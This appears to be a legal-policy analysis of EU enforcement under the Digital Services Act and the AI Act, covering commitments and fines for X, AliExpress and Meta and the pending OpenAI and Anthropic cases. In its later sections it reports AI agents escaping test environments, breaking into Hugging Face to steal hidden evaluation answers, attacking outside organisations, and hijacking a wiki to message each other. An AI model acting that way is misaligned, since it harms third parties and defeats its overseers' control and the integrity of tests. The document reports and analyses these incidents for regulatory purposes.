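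After the fine, X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 working days to deal with the other infringements (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026 (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)). A company that never settles may therefore still end up agreeing its remedies with the Commission.

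#### AliExpress

AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, settled with the Commission but was also fined. The Commission opened proceedings on 14 March 2024. On 18 June 2025 it made several of AliExpress's commitments binding, including some on its systems for verifying, monitoring and detecting certain risks (European Commission, *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). On the same day it sent AliExpress preliminary findings about illegal products.

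Thirteen months later the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine so far under the DSA. Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026) reports that the fine was for conduct until at least June 2025. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not adequately reflect the company's improvements. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports that the company also complained that the Commission gave it too little credit for its voluntary commitments.

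The Commission fined AliExpress because it had overestimated how well its detection system worked, underestimated its moderators' workload, and failed to measure properly whether its moderation stopped illegal products from reappearing in similar forms. Dishonest traders could get around its checks by listing a product in the wrong category, much as people get around an AI model's filters. The Commission wanted evidence from AliExpress that its safeguards worked against people trying to defeat them, and it is likely to ask AI providers for the same.

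AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan. A board of national regulators then has a month to give its opinion and the Commission another month to decide, so a decision could come around 20 December. Temu, another marketplace, had already received a €200 million fine for similar breaches, and by late October the EU had backed Temu's action plan (Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026)).

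#### Meta

The latest commitments came from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Commission made them binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will also add a text box to its appeals form and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

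Three days later, the Commission sent Meta preliminary findings on scam adverts, as part of the same proceedings (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). It thought Meta had not properly assessed the risk of such adverts or done enough to reduce it. Meta can still contest these findings. As with AliExpress, the Commission continued to pursue the rest of the case after settling one part.

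### How long the cases took

Times in the table are measured from the opening of formal proceedings and rounded to the nearest month. For the DSA cases, the table includes only offers that the Commission announced. The companies may have sent several drafts in private.

| Case | Opened | Known offers | Time to outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 30 November 2010 | 3 | 79 months | Offers refused, then a €2.42 billion fine |
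| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | 1 | 105 days | Commitments binding |
| AliExpress, settled part | 14 March 2024 | 1 | 15 months | Commitments binding |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | None | 28 months | €550 million fine |
| TikTok, advertising repository | 19 February 2024 | 1 | 22 months | Commitments binding for five years |
| X | 18 December 2023 | None | 24 months | €120 million fine |
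| Meta, reporting and appeals | 30 April 2024 | 1 | 31 months | Commitments binding |

Commitments were not always faster than fines. Meta's took longer than either DSA fine in the table, and TikTok's commitments on advertising took almost as long as the fine on X. In Google's case, nearly 18 months passed between the preliminary assessment and the refusal, and almost 34 more between the refusal and the fine.

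AI companies often replace their models within a year. If the Commission took as long to decide a case about an AI model as it took to decide its case against X, the provider might no longer sell the model by then. This gives the Commission a strong reason to use its power to request measures before formal proceedings end. It also makes a long series of revised offers less acceptable, because a provider that took ten months over three offers, as Google did, could release a new model in the meantime.

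These seven outcomes are weak evidence of what the Commission will do under the AI Act. The Commission chose which cases to open and which outcomes to announce. The public would probably never learn of an offer that a platform made privately and an official turned down, so refusals may be more common than they appear. The companies are also among the largest in the world and can afford years of negotiation and litigation, which a small AI provider cannot.

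The subject matter differs too, since a promise about a form or a database is much easier to check than one about a filter. This may have mattered in the DSA cases, where the Commission accepted commitments on databases, forms and a rewards programme but imposed its largest fine over safeguards that dishonest traders could evade. However, X's fine was partly about its advertising database, and AliExpress's accepted commitments covered some detection systems. Still, an AI provider that offers a better filter should probably expect more doubts than TikTok faced over its database.

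### What could carry over to AI models

An AI provider can revise its offer during the structured dialogue, much as Google did during its talks. But Google had the Commission's concerns in writing before it made its first offer. An AI provider may have to ask for the concerns in writing, or it could learn what they are only after making its first offer.

Comments from outsiders changed the result in *Google Shopping*, but the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to seek them before accepting an offer. The Commission could still ask for comments informally, though it would have to protect the provider's confidential information, and describing a safeguard in detail could help people bypass it.

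A downstream provider whose complaint led to formal proceedings is a partial exception, because it has a right to comment before the proceedings close. That right would apply if the Commission accepted a late offer and then closed the case. But comments from one customer would be a poor substitute for those of the nineteen complainants in the Google case. Google's rivals knew the market well and stood to gain from a stricter remedy, whereas downstream providers depend on the model and may prefer a weak safeguard to one that makes their own product less useful. Independent safety researchers might be better at spotting a weak offer, but they have no right to see it.

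The risk of accepting inadequate commitments is therefore greater under the AI Act. In 2014 the complainants' comments led the Commission to change its mind about an offer it had welcomed. With an AI model, the Commission might discover a weakness only after making the commitments binding. It could reduce this risk by having its own evaluators or members of the scientific panel test the proposed safeguard first.

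In competition cases, companies often agree to pay for a monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm that checks whether they keep their commitments and reports to the Commission. Article 93(3) of the AI Act doesn't mention trustees, but a provider could include one in its offer. The Commission could then make that part binding, provided it forms part of the measures to reduce the risk. If the provider doesn't offer a trustee, the Commission can't add one to the commitments. The trustee would need to be able to test the AI model, so it would be more like a specialist laboratory than an accounting firm.

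An AI provider could also offer commitments with deadlines and end dates. Meta has four months to carry out its commitments, and TikTok's last for five years. Five years is a long time for a promise about one model, so it would make more sense for the commitments to cover later versions as well, or to end when the provider stops supplying the model.

The DSA's action plans are harder to apply to the AI Act. When the Commission decides that a platform has broken the DSA, the platform must propose remedies, which a board of national regulators reviews. The AI Act has no such procedure for model providers, and a fine under Article 101 doesn't oblige them to submit a plan. To make sure that a provider fixes the problem as well as paying, the Commission would have to request measures under Article 93(1), before or alongside the fine.

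## Where do the OpenAI and Anthropic cases stand?

As of 6 December 2026, both cases are at the information-request stage. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and it is still assessing the replies. Neither company has publicly offered commitments, and the Commission has not publicly requested measures or opened formal proceedings. It may open proceedings within weeks. The companies could then argue that the AI Act does not cover internal testing, and that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened before 2 August 2026.

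### The summer's incidents

An agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the agent was trying to cheat on an evaluation by stealing the hidden answers.

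Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement. At first it did not know which model the agent was using. On 21 July OpenAI said that models it was testing were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

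OpenAI has also reported an earlier episode to the Commission. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI sent it.

The Commission's statement on the start of enforcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), lists "loss of control" and "cyber offense" among the systemic risks the rules cover. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning about both. Measures to keep models inside their test environments would therefore be the kind of commitment Article 93(3) allows, if the Act applies to the tests at all.

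### From the first requests to the December reports

The AI Office's first formal requests, on 24 August, were about much more than these incidents. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
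- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

Virkkunen said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Talking to the AI Office early may spare a provider a formal request. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores both. The Act does not require a second request, so a provider may not get one.

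In October the focus moved to the incidents. The European Commission says the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Three days after the meeting, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that she had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with several Chinese companies she did not identify.

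Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported, on 14 October, that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is not entirely clear whether these were new requests or the August ones. Stanciuc dates them to October, but the topics Virkkunen described that month largely match the August list.

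The Commission asked for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that quotes a Commission spokesperson on the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

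Incident reports and replies to information requests are not part of a structured dialogue, so the AI Office would not be refusing commitments in the legal sense if it called a promise in one of them inadequate. Still, a company could easily mistake its answer to the question about changed practices for an offer of commitments. Incident reports also cover planned measures, and Regnier has said that companies must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take".

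On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed neither date, and its spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. An article by Stanciuc on 6 December reported no further developments.

| Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
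| Informal contacts | Both companies supplied documents voluntarily, and the AI Office found them insufficient |
| Requests for information | The companies have replied, and the Commission is assessing the replies |
| Evaluation of a model | None announced |
| Structured dialogue under Article 93(2) | None announced |
| Offer of commitments | None announced |
| Request for measures | None announced |
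| Formal proceedings | Not open, but possible in December or January |

The spokesperson's statement suggests that the Commission had not used its other formal powers against the companies. It does not rule out private talks in which a company raised the idea of commitments.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page likewise states that such activities before release "are not subject to this regulation". On this basis, Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He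 thought it was a stretch to say an agent had been put into service because it had escaped during development.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to the same outlet, said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But in the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

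The comparison is hard to find in the text, though it is intuitive. The exclusion depends on whether the model was already on the market, not on where the damage occurred. Impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but it doesn't determine whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) makes an exception to the exclusion for "testing in real world conditions". The escaped agent did act in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to break into Hugging Face.

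The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was released and available in Europe, so its provider had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Tests on a released model do not take place "prior to" its release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version from the one on sale, or that the other model caused the breach. Anthropic's position likewise depends on whether the Claude model was on the EU market during the tests.

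Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would mean little if the Act ignored everything a company did before release. The companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to a model already on the market, and that "development" refers to risks built into that model, not to accidents during research.

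The Commission's safest argument is probably a combination of the last two. It could treat an escape as evidence that a provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market did not properly assess and mitigate that model's risks, without having to claim that the Act applies to every laboratory experiment. This argument would be weaker for a model that no EU customer had ever been able to use.

OpenAI may already have weakened its position. An earlier article that Euractiv links to reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. But companies often notify an authority as a precaution, and a notification does not extend the scope of the law. Relying on the exemption to withhold information is also risky for either company, because the Commission needs to know which version was being tested, and whether it was on sale, to decide whether the exemption applies.

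### Can the Commission fine conduct from before August 2026?

The Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July, and Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents by the end of that month. Both came before 2 August, when the Commission gained powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press explains.

The Commission could argue that the companies had known about the fines since the EU adopted the Act in 2024, and that a breach in July was just as unlawful as one in August. In competition cases, the EU courts have allowed it to apply stricter fining guidelines to earlier conduct because companies could foresee the change. But in those cases the Commission already had the power to fine when the conduct took place. Article 101 did not yet apply to model providers in July 2026, so a fine for the intrusion alone would be hard to reconcile with the Charter's rule against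 retroactively heavier penalties.

The Commission could defend a fine much more easily if, after 2 August, either company kept using inadequate test environments or still had not assessed the risk properly. It could then use the July events as evidence of what the company knew, even if it could not count them towards the duration of the infringement.

Late reporting could also be a continuing infringement. The takeover of the German wiki happened in the spring, and Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". If OpenAI was required to report the takeover but did so only after 2 August, the Commission could try to fine it for the delay after that date. This depends on when OpenAI sent the report, which the Commission has not disclosed, and on whether the testing exemption applied.

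The timing of the July events is less of a problem for orders than for fines. A request for mitigation measures aims to reduce a current risk, so the Commission could rely on what the incidents revealed without punishing anyone for them. The Commission could also fine a provider for false answers to the requests sent since August, because its power to fine was already in force when it sent them.

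### What if either company made an offer and the Commission refused it?

Suppose OpenAI entered a structured dialogue in January 2027 and offered to run its most dangerous tests only on computers without internet access, and to tell the AI Office within 24 hours if a model escaped. The Commission might reject the offer because no outsider would inspect the test environments, or because it would not cover agents that OpenAI's staff use in their daily work.

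The refusal alone would change nothing for OpenAI. The Commission would need to conduct an evaluation before it could order better safeguards, and it has not announced one. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation, and the Board last met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. The AI Office could presumably consult the Board in writing before then, or it may already have done so in private.

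Restricting or withdrawing a model would be a poor remedy for escapes during testing. European customers would lose the product while the company continued the same tests outside the EU. The Commission would therefore have difficulty showing that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, unless the released model posed a similar danger when customers used it.

If the Commission refuses the commitments, formal proceedings are the more likely next step, since it is reportedly preparing them anyway. Once it opens them, the companies can probably still propose commitments, but the Commission can no longer order interim measures.

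The dispute about testing gives both sides a reason to settle. If the Commission accepted commitments on test environments, it could get safeguards it might not be able to impose, much as *Alrosa* allows it to do in competition law. The companies would avoid a possible fine and a ruling that their laboratories fall under the Act. A company could offer commitments and still maintain that the Act does not apply to its tests, because a commitment decision does not require a finding of infringement.

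If the Commission refused an offer, it would give up this advantage and might have to defend its interpretation of Article 2(8) in court. It might refuse anyway if it wanted a precedent for other laboratories. Refusing an offer that solved the problem would still be risky, because a court could later reject the Commission's reading of the exemption and leave it with neither a fine nor binding safeguards.

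### Political will

Virkkunen has repeatedly defended the existing rules. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she considered them adequate for dealing with rogue agents. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. She has also said that companies should not put a system on the market if they call it very dangerous, although she suspected that some such warnings were marketing.

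Critics in the European Parliament wanted faster action. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog.

In November, civil society groups including The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for full enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Two members of the Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The groups also asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare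 about themselves.

But the letter's request for the whole ladder is hard to apply to these two cases while the Commission has no evaluation to rely on. The letter is more persuasive on verification. If the Commission received commitments now, it would have to judge them largely on what the companies had told it, unless it tested the models or inspected the safeguards itself.

Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) suggests that von der Leyen wants a slower race between AI companies. However, a New York Times investigation in September found that she and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to increase regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

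The geopolitical pressure comes mainly from the United States. President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation, arguing that it would harm innovation. Virkkunen replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. This dispute is more about global rules than about the two cases, but both companies are American, and the US government has already applied to support X in its court challenge to a Digital Services Act fine.

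American opposition is not uniform, though. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU then renewed its push for a global agreement, the Financial Times reported. The Commission may therefore find it somewhat easier to open proceedings now than in August, but there is no direct evidence that American pressure delayed them.

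### Can the AI Office handle the cases?

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees in July, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the New York Times gave a similar figure in September. Five members of the Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

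The AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, in addition to any outside experts, Mätzler reports. It also gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, although the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to the same model before the enforcement powers began. Virkkunen responded to such problems by saying that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. The Commission has also promised a plan for structured access to frontier models.

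Even with legal power, the evaluators would face practical problems. To judge whether a test environment is secure, they would need to examine how the company runs its tests, not just send questions to the finished model. They might have to do this at two companies at once while also monitoring Google and other large developers.

The staff shortage makes commitments attractive because they could save the Commission a long investigation, but only if someone can check them. The AI Office would have to monitor a promise to improve internal security for years, so it would have good reason to refuse an offer that relied entirely on its own staff for the checks. OpenAI or Anthropic would have a better chance if it offered to pay for independent inspections of its test environments and give the AI Office the full results.
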